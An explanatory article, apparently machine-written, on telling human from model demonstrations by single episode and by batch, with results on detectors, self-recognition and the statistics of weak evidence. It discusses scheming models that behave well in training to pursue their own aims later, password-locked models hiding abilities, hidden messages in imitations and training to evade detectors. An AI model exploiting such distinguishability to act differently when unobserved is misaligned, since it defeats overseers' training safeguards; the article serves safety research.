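# Telling human from model demonstrations by single episode and by whole dataset

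## Why the source of a demonstration might need to be hidden

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by copying examples of behaviour, called demonstrations, that traditionally come from people. The approach is more common than its name suggests. Object recognition systems copy the people who labelled the pictures, and translation systems copy translators, as the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out in *How common is imitation?* (2016).

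Fine-tuning a language model on human-written answers is the example that matters most here. A language model is a program that gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Developers first train it on a very large body of documents and then fine-tune it on a smaller set of demonstrations. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, describe such a set as pairs of a prompt x and an expert's response y. In one of their examples the prompt asks how to write to a professor about a late assignment, and the response recommends a polite explanation and supplies a draft. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters so as to raise

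log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁),

where π is the probability that the model assigns and y₁ to yₘ are the tokens of the response. In every term the model predicts one token from the expert's earlier tokens. In use, it continues from its own. After a few thousand examples, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of this kind of training, the model's output starts to look like the examples in format and phrasing. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, began with answers that hired labelers wrote, as *Large Language Models* (2026) recounts.

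An episode is one complete demonstration, such as an answer, a dialogue or a sequence of actions. Its source is the human or model that produced it. A demonstrator, or annotator, is a person who produces episodes for training. A corpus is a collection of episodes that developers train on or that someone examines as a group.

Many demonstration datasets no longer come only from people. Expert demonstrations are slow and costly to collect, and the survey *Deep Research* (2025) describes two substitutes: a stronger model writes episodes for a weaker one, or a model trains repeatedly on its own episodes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that demonstrations often came from the developers' own older checkpoints (saved earlier versions of a model). This is harmless for most purposes, but it matters for a safety argument that relies on people having written the training episodes.

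### The indistinguishability requirement

Imitation is appealing for safety because a system that predicts what its user would do, and does that, "never does anything you wouldn't do", as Christiano put it in *Against mimicry*. He went on to doubt that this holds. *An issue with training schemers with supervised fine-tuning* (Roger, 2024) presents a later argument, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, about when it holds for a model that developers have reason to distrust. In this literature, a scheming model is one that behaves well in training so that it can pursue its own aims later.

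The easy case is a task with a one-token answer. Suppose a lab has a billion such tasks, for instance deciding whether a piece of code contains a bug. People answer a random 1% of them, the lab trains the model on those answers, and the model does the rest. Training would quickly remove any habit of answering wrongly on purpose, so the model could make only a few such errors in the ten million training tasks. It cannot distinguish those tasks from the others, so the same error rate applies to the rest, and the lab should expect at most a few hundred deliberate errors in the billion.

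Longer answers bring in a further condition. Imitation constrains a model's behaviour only where the model cannot tell its training episodes, which people wrote, from its own output in use. If it can tell them apart, good behaviour on the first is weak evidence about behaviour on the second. This is the indistinguishability requirement, and it rests on a set of assumptions that the write-up lists openly:

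- The models are around human level or above.
- They are scheming, and they know how their developers train and deploy them.
- The developers want useful work from them all the same.
- Training tasks look the same as the tasks met in use, for example because the developers drew them at random from those tasks.
- Ordinary training works, in the sense that the model cannot steer its own updates and does not need enormous numbers of examples to change.
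- No model can cause a catastrophe in a handful of actions.
- Even when it tries its best, a model cannot perfectly predict the probabilities of what the human demonstrators would do.

Without random sampling, the topic of a prompt could reveal whether the prompt belongs to training, however well the answer imitated a person. Roger's variant for tasks that change slowly is to train on the first 0.5% of the stream and then on one task in every 200. The last assumption is the problem, because an imperfect predictor leaves traces, and recognising a trace is often easier than avoiding it. Roger's example is a model that has learned from functions of exactly 100 lines. It may often miss that length when writing a function, yet it could easily recognise that a function is not 100 lines long.

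The assumption that training works has some experimental support. Roger cites work on password-locked models, which hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. On tasks with answers of around a hundred tokens, one to four demonstrations of correct behaviour mostly removed the deliberate failures. This is encouraging for short answers but provides little evidence about projects that run to many thousands of tokens.

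A commenter on the write-up objected that none of this is specific to scheming. Researchers in imitation learning have long known that a model drifts into situations its demonstrations never covered, and that its errors then accumulate. Roger accepted the point and amended the text, but maintained that the danger is catastrophic only if the model can tell the situations apart and is also scheming. He considered an honest model with recognisable output to be just an imperfect imitator.

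Cohen and Hutter (2025) doubt that a scheming imitator would arise at all. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, they argue that training a model to imitate people aims at a safe target, "indistinguishability from humans", because an imitator that took control of humanity would be imitating people very poorly. They also give two arguments against a hidden schemer. First, a goal-directed part of the model would have no need to represent a world that lasts beyond the next training update. Second, its only useful job during training would be to pass along the output of the part that imitates, which "a rock could do", so training should gradually remove it. They concede that the second argument is not conclusive.

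The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Roger and Greenblatt assume a schemer as a precaution and do not try to show that one is likely. Cohen and Hutter expect an advanced imitator to copy people well, whereas the last assumption on Roger's list is that the copy will differ in the details. Both sides give great weight to whether the imitation can pass for the original, which can be measured.

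### Imitation as a game with a judge

Christiano had earlier turned the idea into a game. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, the players are Hugh, a human; Arthur, an AI system that tries to pass for Hugh; and Eva, a second AI system that looks at an output and guesses which of them produced it. When Eva sees the two outputs side by side, she scores 1 for a right guess and −1 for a wrong one, and Arthur gets the opposite score. Hugh must always accomplish the task, but otherwise he tries to imitate Arthur, so that Arthur has something he is able to copy.

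Christiano assumes that the game settles when one player is stuck. The hoped-for result is that Eva cannot tell Hugh and Arthur apart. Otherwise, either Hugh cannot do the task while looking like Arthur, or Arthur cannot look like Hugh. Arthur can learn a task this way only if he and Hugh can both do it in ways that Eva cannot tell apart. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, Arthur does not learn to move from the game, even though each can move.

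The value of a stalemate with Eva depends on what Eva can detect. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano compares the game with a method that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004, in which the judge is a simple linear classifier. The learner in that method reproduces every quirk of the expert that the classifier can measure, but it need not match the rest. *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* gives an extreme case in which a person supplies photographs of cat drawings and the imitator supplies similar photographs with messages hidden in them. A judge that cannot detect the messages will rate the imitation as perfect.

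Christiano worried more about cases where exact imitation is impossible. In *Against mimicry*, a person stacks blocks in about three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time; the pile collapses the other 5%. A robot can stack the blocks only if it takes ten seconds, but it can knock them over just as a person does. The person never takes ten seconds, so a judge would recognise a slow, successful robot every time. If the robot instead fails on purpose in every trial, the judge's best rule is to answer "human" for a standing tower and "robot" for a collapse. With equal numbers of human and robot trials, that rule is right 97.5% of the time, so the failing robot counts as the better imitator. The user wanted the slow success, even though no person ever demonstrated it. A developer who aims only to hide the source of a demonstration can therefore make the robot worse at the task.

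### Two levels of distinguishability

The judge in the block example sees one trial at a time. Per-episode distinguishability is how much better than chance an observer can identify the source of an episode from that episode alone. Its maximum depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and model episodes, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. When both sources are equally likely, the best possible observer is right with probability (1 + TV)/2. The TV between the failing robot's episodes and the person's is 0.95, which gives the 97.5% accuracy in the example.

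Now suppose a better robot stacks at human speed but drops the pile in 10% of trials, while the person drops it in 5%. The TV falls to 0.05, and the best judge of a single trial is right only 52.5% of the time. In a thousand independent trials, the person will drop the pile about 50 times and the robot about 100 times. If the judge sees all thousand trials and knows that one player produced them, guessing "robot" whenever there are more than 75 drops will be wrong less than 1% of the time.

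Dataset-level distinguishability is how much better than chance an observer can name the source of many episodes when the observer knows they share one. Such a set of episodes, for example a batch from one supplier or the output of one account, is a shared-source group. Knowing that the episodes belong together matters because an observer who receives the thousand trials shuffled among other players' trials, without player names, cannot simply count one player's collapses.

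Telling human from model demonstrations means comparing ways of producing text, whether by single episode or by whole dataset. *Mathematical foundations of modern cryptography* (2002) makes the same point for strings of bits. Indistinguishability has no meaning for a single string, since either of the two distributions being compared could have produced it.

### Three observers

Computer scientists define indistinguishability relative to a class of observers. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a medical board auditing a program that predicts five-year survival. The board tries to tell real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random according to the program's predictions. The program passes if no test in the permitted class gives noticeably different results on the two. The standard gets stricter as the board's access grows from samples alone to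 the predictions, then to answers to its own queries, and finally to the program's code.

Demonstrations have at least three observers, and they too differ in access. A human reader has the text and some experience. A trained detector has learned from texts with known sources. The model in training has its own probabilities and internal states. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compares the last two on three sets of German texts and reports some results for people. The table gives AUROC, the chance that an observer scores a random model text above a random human one, where 0.5 is guessing. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal states. The figures for probes and answers, and one for word frequencies, are converted from Laubrock's sensitivity measure.

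| Observer | Chat messages | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on word frequencies | 0.89 | at least 0.99 | at least 0.99 |
| EditLens, a detector trained on English | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Probes, median over models | 0.83 | 0.97 | above 0.99 |
| Answers of Qwen3 8B after fine-tuning | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.49 |

Human readers perform close to chance in most of the studies that Laubrock reviews, though participants in a separate experiment reached 0.82 on the chat messages. Surprisingly, when Laubrock asked models who wrote a text, their answers were often no better than guessing, even though the information is present inside them. Qwen3 tended to rate the human chats and news as more AI-like. These were small models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, but larger commercial models also did badly in pilot work, where GPT-5.4 attributed at most 7% of its own chat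 messages to an AI and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes mixed results from earlier attempts to ask models whether they recognise their own output.

A model can also detect the difference without being prompted to. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of models' predictions, which is how widely they spread probability over possible next tokens. Five fine-tuned models were given answers to the same 20 prompts, and each had its lowest entropy on the answers it had written itself. In a model family with checkpoints from every training stage, the effect was essentially absent before fine-tuning on demonstrations and appeared with it. The other answers all came from other models, so the comparison shows that a model can recognize its own text, but not how well the same signal separates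 that text from human writing.

The safety argument concerns whether the third observer, the model itself, can tell human text from model-written text. A human reader's failure to see a difference offers little reassurance that the model can't, and neither does a model's denial when asked. Roger and Greenblatt propose mixing human continuations into model-written text and also training models directly to tell the two sources apart. Because the resulting detector is similar to the model in question, its accuracy is a closer measure of what that model can distinguish.

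### Small differences and dependence

A corpus can reveal what its episodes do not. Suppose n independent human episodes are replaced with model episodes one at a time. If a test separates the all-human batch from the all-model batch with advantage ε, the n replacements together account for ε, so at least one accounts for ε/n or more. Because each replacement changes only one episode, an advantage of ε on n independent samples implies an advantage of at least ε/n on a single sample, a relation that Dwork and colleagues also use. The difference may be slight in every episode or clear in a few.

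There is an exception for observers with limited computing power. *Computational Indistinguishability* (Goldreich and Sudan, 1998) studies pairs of distributions that an efficient program can tell apart with k samples but not with fewer. Such pairs cannot exist if efficient programs can generate both distributions, or if the observer may use suitable information prepared in advance. The exception largely doesn't apply to an observer who has labelled episodes from both sources, because the observer can use them to fill in the rest of the batch.

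The replacement argument fails when the episodes are not independent. Suppose a robot drops the pile on exactly every twentieth trial, counting from a random start. Its marginal distribution, the distribution of one trial considered alone, is the same as the person's, with 95% success and 5% collapse. But its joint distribution, which includes how the trials depend on one another, is different, and an observer who watched a hundred trials in order would see the pattern. So if an observer can identify the source of a corpus but not of any single episode, either single episodes differ slightly on average between the two sources, or the episodes depend on one another differently.

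## What a single episode can reveal

An observer can judge the source of a single episode by its wording, length and choice of content, and by the prompt if it is visible. How often the observer can identify the source correctly depends on how much the human and model distributions differ.

### The best possible guess

Write h(x) for the probability that the human source produces episode x, and m(x) for the probability that the model does. For a set E of episodes, h(E) and m(E) are the total probabilities of the set. In this notation, the total variation distance is

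TV = max over E of |m(E) − h(E)|.

Every guessing rule picks out a set E of episodes to call "model" and calls the rest "human". When both sources are equally likely, the rule is right with probability

½ m(E) + ½ (1 − h(E)) = ½ + ½ (m(E) − h(E)).

The first term covers the model episodes that the rule labels correctly, and the second covers the human ones. Since m(E) − h(E) cannot exceed TV, no rule does better than (1 + TV)/2. Labeling an episode "model" whenever m(x) is larger than h(x) reaches this limit.

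The equal odds matter because if a model wrote 1% of a corpus, an observer who always answers "human" would be right 99% of the time without reading anything.

Most studies therefore report AUROC, which does not depend on the mix of sources. A detector gives each episode a score and flags those above some threshold. Lowering the threshold raises the share of model episodes that it flags (the true positive rate), but also the share of human episodes (the false positive rate). AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the first rate against the second. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a limit on this area. At any threshold the flagged episodes form a set E, so the true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV, and it can never exceed 1. The area under the highest curve that obeys both conditions gives

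AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

For the better block-stacking robot, whose TV of 0.05 allowed a best accuracy of 52.5% on one trial, AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.05 − 0.00125, or about 0.549. This limit is higher than the best accuracy because AUROC corresponds to an easier task, in which the observer sees one episode from each source and has to say which is which. Even the best detector may not reach the limit. A stacking trial has only two possible outcomes, so the two trials often end the same way, and the best AUROC for this robot is only 0.525. In general, the best detector's AUROC lies between (1 + TV)/2 and the limit.

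| TV | Best accuracy at equal odds | Limit on AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 52.5% | 0.549 |
| 0.20 | 60% | 0.68 |
| 0.50 | 75% | 0.875 |
| 0.89 | 94.5% | 0.994 |

The last row comes from an example in the same paper. A plagiarism checker that catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text needs a TV of at least 0.89.

Nobody can compute the TV distance for real text directly, because the number of possible texts is roughly the vocabulary size raised to the power of the text's length. Sadasivan and colleagues instead sorted all tokens into five groups, replaced each token with its group's label, and compared how often each sequence of labels occurred in web pages and in the output of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The estimated distance was smaller for larger versions of GPT-2 at every sequence length they tried. Grouping discards most of what distinguishes two texts, so the estimates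 support the trend but give little idea of the true distance.

From this trend they argued that better models would become harder to detect. That may hold for models that only predict human text, as GPT-2 did. Chat assistants are trained further with other aims, and detectors now do very well on their prose. *IDEALENS* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram 4, a commercial detector, on 19 sets of documents written entirely by people or entirely by AI. On average, the detector flagged 97.3% of the AI documents and 0.3% of the human ones, which puts the typical TV at around 0.97 or higher. A model fine-tuned to copy particular demonstrators should be harder to detect.

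### What a detector's score proves

Turned around, the AUROC limit gives a minimum for TV:

TV ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUROC)).

If a detector scores well on enough test episodes, the two sources are distinguishable, even if other detectors fail to separate them. A score of 0.5 proves almost nothing, because it only shows that the difference between the sources is at least zero. It sets no upper limit on that difference, so another detector may still tell them apart.

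*Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2026) shows how far detectors can disagree about the same text. In the first experiment, three modest-sized open models wrote Reddit comments, and four detectors tried to separate these from human comments. FastDetectGPT and Binoculars are standard detectors that rely on a language model's probabilities and need no labelled examples. StyleDetect converts a comment into a list of numbers that represents its writing style, and compares this with 100 comments by the same model. SemDetect uses the same 100 comments but represents meaning instead of style. The table gives each detector's average score on unaltered text and the minimum TV it implies.

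| Detector | AUROC | Minimum TV |
|---|---|---|
| FastDetectGPT | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| Binoculars | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| SemDetect | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| StyleDetect | 0.97 | 0.76 |

An ideal observer would classify the comments correctly at least 88% of the time, though someone who had run only the first two detectors might have concluded that the comments were hard to tell apart. StyleDetect had the advantage of 100 examples, but SemDetect had the same examples and did little better than the standard detectors, so most of the gain came from looking at style.

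The researchers also trained the models to evade FastDetectGPT, and its AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.35. This is worse than guessing because the detector now tended to rank human comments as more machine-like, so anyone who noticed could reverse its scores and get back to 0.65. StyleDetect still scored 0.96. In a second experiment, a style-transfer tool called TinyStyler made the text harder for StyleDetect to identify, lowering its AUROC from 0.98 to 0.87, but easier for Binoculars, whose AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.92.

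Rivera Soto and colleagues then built a rewriting model that did better. They trained it to turn paraphrases back into the original words of particular human authors, and then to evade a detector they had trained on the model's output. Given 16 texts by an author, it rewrote AI comments in that author's style. Single comments evaded every detector in the study, although the detectors could again distinguish them from human writing when given several documents together. Of these experiments, this one is closest to fine-tuning a model on particular demonstrators. It suggests that imitation can make single episodes much harder to attribute, at least for the detectors they tried.

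A detector can also use a document's structure instead of its wording. Rajendhran and colleagues built IdeaLens, which first reduces a document to an outline of what it does and in what order. They trained it on outlines of about a million web documents, using Pangram's classification of each document as the label. To test it, they gave 17 computer science students and faculty members the outlines of 50 stories by GPT-5.6 Sol and had them write the stories without seeing the originals. Pangram 4 flagged 8% of the results as AI, and IdeaLens flagged 68%. When AI instead wrote documents from detailed human outlines, Pangram 4 flagged 92.4% and IdeaLens flagged 6.8%.

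People who write demonstrations may take a plan from a chatbot and write it up themselves. Labeling such an episode "human" is correct for the words but misleading for the content, because the plan came from a model. Similarly, a developer who rewords model answers to sound human changes only the wording, which is one of several things an observer could check.

### Why longer episodes reveal more

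A long episode contains many small choices, and each can carry a little evidence. The best guessing rule compares m(x) with h(x), and the logarithm of their ratio splits into one term per token, much like the fine-tuning objective:

log [m(x)/h(x)] = Σ log [m(xₜ | earlier tokens) / h(xₜ | earlier tokens)].

Wherever the two sources differ, these terms are positive on average if the model wrote the text and negative on average if a person did. If the differences are spread fairly evenly through the text, the sum moves away from zero roughly in proportion to length, while its random scatter grows only with about the square root of length, so the two cases overlap less in longer texts.

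Suppose people begin 5% of their sentences with "However", a model begins 10% that way, and the sentences are otherwise alike and independent of one another. An observer who sees one sentence can be right at most 52.5% of the time, the same as for the block-stacking robot. With 20 sentences, the best rule is to answer "model" if two or more begin with "However", which is right about 67% of the time. With 100 sentences, the cutoff is eight and accuracy rises to about 83%.

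*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) uses this reasoning to answer the pessimism of Sadasivan and colleagues. It treats the sentences of a text as separate samples and shows that detection can work even when single sentences are nearly indistinguishable. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, gives the rate for n independent samples:

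TV over n samples = 1 − exp(−n·C + o(n)),

where C is the Chernoff information, a measure of how much the two distributions differ, and o(n) stands for terms that grow more slowly than n. The two positions are compatible. The AUROC limit holds for whatever the detector sees, and if the detector sees a whole essay, the TV that belongs in the formula is that of whole essays.

Sentences in a real episode depend on one another. A writer who starts formally usually stays formal, so the tenth formal sentence adds less evidence than the first. But extra text can never lower the best achievable accuracy, since an observer can ignore it. A long episode also has an advantage over a collection of sentences from unknown sources, because an episode by definition has one source and the observer knows that all the evidence is about that source.

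Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives one sufficient condition for an imitator to stay hidden over a long answer. Let d be the average extra surprise per token, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), when someone predicts human text with the model's probabilities instead of the true human ones. For an answer of n tokens, TV is at most √(n·d/2). To guarantee a TV of 0.05 or less, d must be no more than 0.005 nats for a one-token answer and 0.000005 nats for a 1,000-token answer. An imitator could miss this target and still be hard to detect, because the condition is stricter than necessary, but it shows why Greenblatt's argument is much easier to make for one-token answers than for long projects.

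### A model reading its own text

The model in training has an advantage over an outside detector because it computes a probability for every next token as it processes a text, which gives it m(x) for that text. It doesn't compute h(x) directly, though it has learned a great deal about human writing from its earlier training.

A partial check is possible without h(x). The surprise of a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, and the entropy of a prediction is the average surprise expected if the model picks the token itself. Average surprise and average entropy should therefore be about equal over a long stretch of the model's own text, sampled from its unaltered probabilities. A lasting gap means that the text came from somewhere else or that someone changed the sampling settings, but equality doesn't prove that the text is the model's own.

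The fall in entropy that G. and Lindsey found suggests that models do respond to this kind of information. Their main result is that a model's output entropy is 3 to 4 times lower when it reads on-policy text, meaning text it produced itself, than when it reads other text. To see how the effect depends on size, they compared each model's entropy on its own answers with its entropy on other models' answers, using two or three fine-tuned models at each of four sizes. There was essentially no difference near 2 billion parameters, although the paper's summary describes the effect as holding across size classes. The gap widened with size and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token at around 70 billion.

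In OLMo-3 32B, which was tracked through its training, the effect appeared with supervised fine-tuning, at first only for text in the assistant's turn of a chat. Elsewhere, the fine-tuned checkpoint had higher entropy on its own text than on other models' text. Later training on preferences between answers extended the effect to text outside the assistant's turn, and reinforcement learning strengthened it. This is a problem for the safety argument because demonstrations go in the assistant's turn, where imitation training seems to create a sensitivity to authorship.

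Part of the mechanism appears to run through surprise. The researchers fixed a context, appended one token chosen to be more or less surprising, and measured the entropy of the next prediction. The results roughly fitted a line:

relative change in entropy ≈ a × (surprise − entropy)/entropy + b.

The slope a was similar in all the settings they tried. The constant b was close to zero for ordinary web text but strongly negative in a chat, so entropy in a chat fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. They could also raise or lower the entropy by pushing the model's internal state along the direction that tracks surprise. A human demonstration that keeps surprising the model should therefore keep the model's entropy high, although they did not test this with human answers.

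Only one direct comparison used ordinary web pages instead of other models' answers. In it, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on the web text. The web text also had no chat formatting and covered different subjects, so authorship can explain only part of the gap, and how much is unknown.

In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) compared models with people on the same task. They took 8,192 BBC news articles with human-written summaries and had four small models summarise the same articles in one or two sentences. Each model then read both kinds of summary. The researchers averaged its activations (the numbers inside the network) over each text and trained a linear classifier to separate human from model summaries. Their baseline was perplexity, the exponential of the average surprise per token. The table gives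 AUROC with and without the prompt in view.

| Model | Activations, with prompt | Perplexity, with prompt | Activations, no prompt | Perplexity, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.323 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.479 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.475 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.998 | 0.971 | 0.986 | 0.523 |

Without the prompt, perplexity was useless for the Llama models and misleading for Ministral, which assigned lower perplexity to the human summaries than to its own. The researchers suspect that some of the human summaries were in Ministral's training data. With the prompt, perplexity alone was nearly perfect. The results with the prompt are the relevant ones for fine-tuning, because a model being fine-tuned on a demonstration is always given the prompt first. One or two sentences were enough, so longer text helps an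 observer but isn't always necessary.

Two caveats apply to this result. First, BBC summaries follow the conventions of one news organisation, and nothing in particular would have led the models to match them. Fine-tuning on those summaries would presumably narrow the gap, but this experiment doesn't measure by how much. Second, the classifier learned from labelled examples, so its success means that the information is present in the activations but doesn't show that the model uses it.

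### Asking the model outright

Results are much weaker when researchers ask models whether they wrote a text. In *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), ten models each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Each model then judged whether it had written each of the 2,000 texts. Always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time, but the models averaged 82.1% on the shorter texts and 72.3% on the longer ones. When asked to pick the author from a list of all ten models, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, while guessing would be right 10% of the time.

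The models' answers seemed to follow habit more than evidence. DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never said yes when asked if they had written a text. On the longer texts, 97.7% of all guesses about the author named a GPT or Claude model, and GPT-4.1 always named itself. Some models' written reasoning associated good text with well-known companies. GPT-5 explained that it answered no because "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea".

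The decline on longer texts shows that more information doesn't help an observer who misuses it. The experiment also included no human text. Models that share training data and methods may write similarly, so telling them apart could be harder than telling any of them from a person.

In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why studies of this kind disagree. They tested 21 models, again only against text by other models, and varied how they asked. Models tended to claim the better-seeming text as their own, so they did well against weaker models and often fell below chance against stronger ones. To correct for this, the researchers estimated each model's accuracy against an opponent of equal rating on a public leaderboard. Average accuracy was 0.60 when the model saw two texts and chose its own, but 0.54 when it judged a single text.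 Qwen 3.0 80B dropped from 0.78 to 0.51. Some drop is expected because choosing between two texts, the task AUROC describes, is easier. Per-episode distinguishability corresponds to judging a single text, which most models did only slightly better than chance.

Whether a model relies on quality or style to tell the demonstrations apart hardly matters for the safety argument. If human demonstrations are reliably worse or better than the model's own output, quality is a real difference between the two sources. A model that is wrong about which source is better will score below chance, as FastDetectGPT did after the evasion training, and could score above chance by reversing its answers.

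The earlier studies that St. Amand and colleagues list suggest that models recognize their own text more easily when the alternative is human text than when it is text by other models. The three studies that included human text all reported at least some recognition. Panickssery and colleagues, for example, found that GPT-4 reliably told its own text from human text, both in pairs and one at a time. The two that used only text by other models, including the one by Bai and colleagues, found little. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also tests self-recognition in 18 models. Each model sees an original text and a continuation and picks the one it more likely wrote.

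A model that can barely tell its own text from another model's may have no trouble telling it from a person's, which is the distinction that matters for human demonstrations. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct is the clearest example. In the study by St. Amand and colleagues, it had an adjusted accuracy of 0.525 when judging single texts against other models' writing. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) asked the same model about one-sentence summaries of news articles, around 30 of its own and 30 by humans. It claimed its own summaries with a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 and the human ones with a probability near zero. The prompts and tasks differ, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

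The model may be recognising a manner of writing more than itself. It was just as ready to claim summaries it had written in the role of a librarian (0.89), but claimed only 5% of those it had written as a pirate. G. points out that low entropy can't be the whole explanation either. Famous passages of Shakespeare have very low entropy for the model because it has memorised them, yet it still denies having written them.

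### How recognition and failed reports can both be true

A model's yes-or-no answer depends on the evidence it has and on how much it needs to answer "yes". A model that has learned to avoid claiming authorship may answer "no" every time, even though its activations separate the two kinds of text almost perfectly, and its accuracy then reflects that habit. This could explain why the classifiers of Ardoin and colleagues were near-perfect while the answers Bai and colleagues collected were poor. Another possible explanation is that the second study included no human text.

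There is also direct evidence that a model's stated verdict and its change in entropy come from different internal processes. G. and Lindsey gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct vague requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". In some trials they prefilled the answer, meaning they wrote its first few words, for instance about haggis. After the model finished the answer, they asked it whether the opening had been prefilled. On the five topics where this worked reliably, it gave the correct verdict a probability of 0.56 to 0.99.

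The researchers then replaced the model's stored representation of the vague request with that of a specific one, "Describe haggis", which matched the answer. The probability of a "prefilled" verdict fell below 0.01 on four topics and to 0.16 on the fifth. The swap worked even after the answer was complete, just before the verdict. So the model seems to compare the answer it would have written with the one in its context, and to do so only when it has to give a verdict. Applying only the part of the swap along the directions that track entropy and surprise did not change the verdict, while applying the remaining part had the full effect.

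*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* similarly concludes that models tell intended from unintended output by checking it against their earlier intentions. This check doesn't identify a human source, since the prefilled words about haggis were the model's own, taken from its answer to the specific request. But a human demonstration will often open in a way the model would not have chosen, so it might fail the same check.

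Two separate processes would also explain some puzzling results. Ackerman and Panickssery found that perplexity poorly predicted which texts Llama-3-8B-Instruct would identify as its own, which is odd if these reports come from the same signal as the fall in entropy. That fall is largest for text in the assistant's turn, but the models that St. Amand and colleagues tested were no better at recognising single texts there, with an average adjusted accuracy of 0.52.

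Failure to report is also fairly easy to train away. St. Amand and colleagues fine-tuned three models to answer "is this yours?", using at most a few hundred labelled examples for each. The models generally improved at that question and at versions they had not practised, such as judging single texts after training on pairs. They also became more likely to rate their own text as the better of two, which they had not been trained to do.

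## How weak evidence adds up over many episodes

An observer who can barely classify one episode may classify a large batch from the same source with confidence. Treating the n episodes in a batch as independent gives the basic rates at which evidence adds up, though real corpora often break this assumption because annotators' habits carry over from one episode to the next.

Evidence adds up over independent episodes as it does over the tokens of one episode. Each episode x contributes one term, its log-likelihood ratio log [m(x)/h(x)]. If the model is the source, the terms average some positive amount a; if a person is the source, they average some negative amount −b. After n episodes the two expected totals are n(a + b) apart. The random scatter of the total, as measured by its standard deviation, grows only to √n·s, where s is the standard deviation of one term. The gap in standard deviations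 is therefore

n(a + b)/(√n·s) = √n·(a + b)/s.

Four times as many episodes make the gap twice as wide.

Suppose a stock phrase occurs in 50% of human episodes and 55% of model episodes, and the sources don't otherwise differ. An episode with the phrase adds log(0.55/0.50), or about 0.095, to the total. An episode without it adds log(0.45/0.50), or about −0.105. The average contribution is 0.005 for model episodes and −0.005 for human episodes, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. For a single episode, the two averages are therefore only a tenth of a standard deviation apart.

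| Episodes in the batch | Gap in standard deviations | Best accuracy at equal odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 56% |
| 100 | 1.0 | 69% |
| 300 | 1.7 | 81% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 94% |
| 3,000 | 5.5 | 99.7% |

In a batch of 1,000 episodes, the phrase occurs in about 500 episodes if the source is human, give or take 16, and in about 550 if the source is a model. The rule is to answer "model" if it occurs in 526 or more. An observer who identifies the source of the batch also identifies the source of every episode in it, even though each episode is still just as hard to classify from its own contents.

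### Hellinger distance and the number of episodes needed

The TV of one episode doesn't determine how quickly the TV of a batch grows. A different measure does, up to a constant factor. The Hellinger distance d_H between the human and model distributions is defined by

d_H² = ½ Σ (√h(x) − √m(x))² = 1 − Σ √(h(x)·m(x)),

where the sums run over all possible episodes. The last sum measures overlap. It is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if no episode could come from both. Overlap has a convenient property that TV lacks: for independent episodes it multiplies, so a batch of n has an overlap of (1 − d_H²)ⁿ.

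Marcussen, Putterman and Vadhan (2024), in *Characterizing the Distinguishability of Product Distributions through Multicalibration*, give the standard bounds that follow:

1 − exp(−n·d_H²) ≤ TV over n episodes ≤ √(2n·d_H²).

When n is far below 1/d_H², the right-hand side is small and no test works well. Once n is a few times 1/d_H², the left-hand side is close to 1 and the best test rarely fails. About 1/d_H² episodes are therefore necessary and sufficient to tell the sources apart with a fixed advantage. In the phrase example, d_H² is 0.00125, so about 800 episodes are needed. The bounds are fairly loose. For 100 episodes, they place the best accuracy between 56% and 75%, and the true figure is 69%.

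The next table compares three phrases, each of which gives a single-episode TV of 0.05 and a best single-episode accuracy of 52.5%.

| Share of human episodes | Share of model episodes | 1/d_H² | Episodes for about 94% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 800 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 10% | 220 | 270 |
| 0% | 5% | 40 | 40 |

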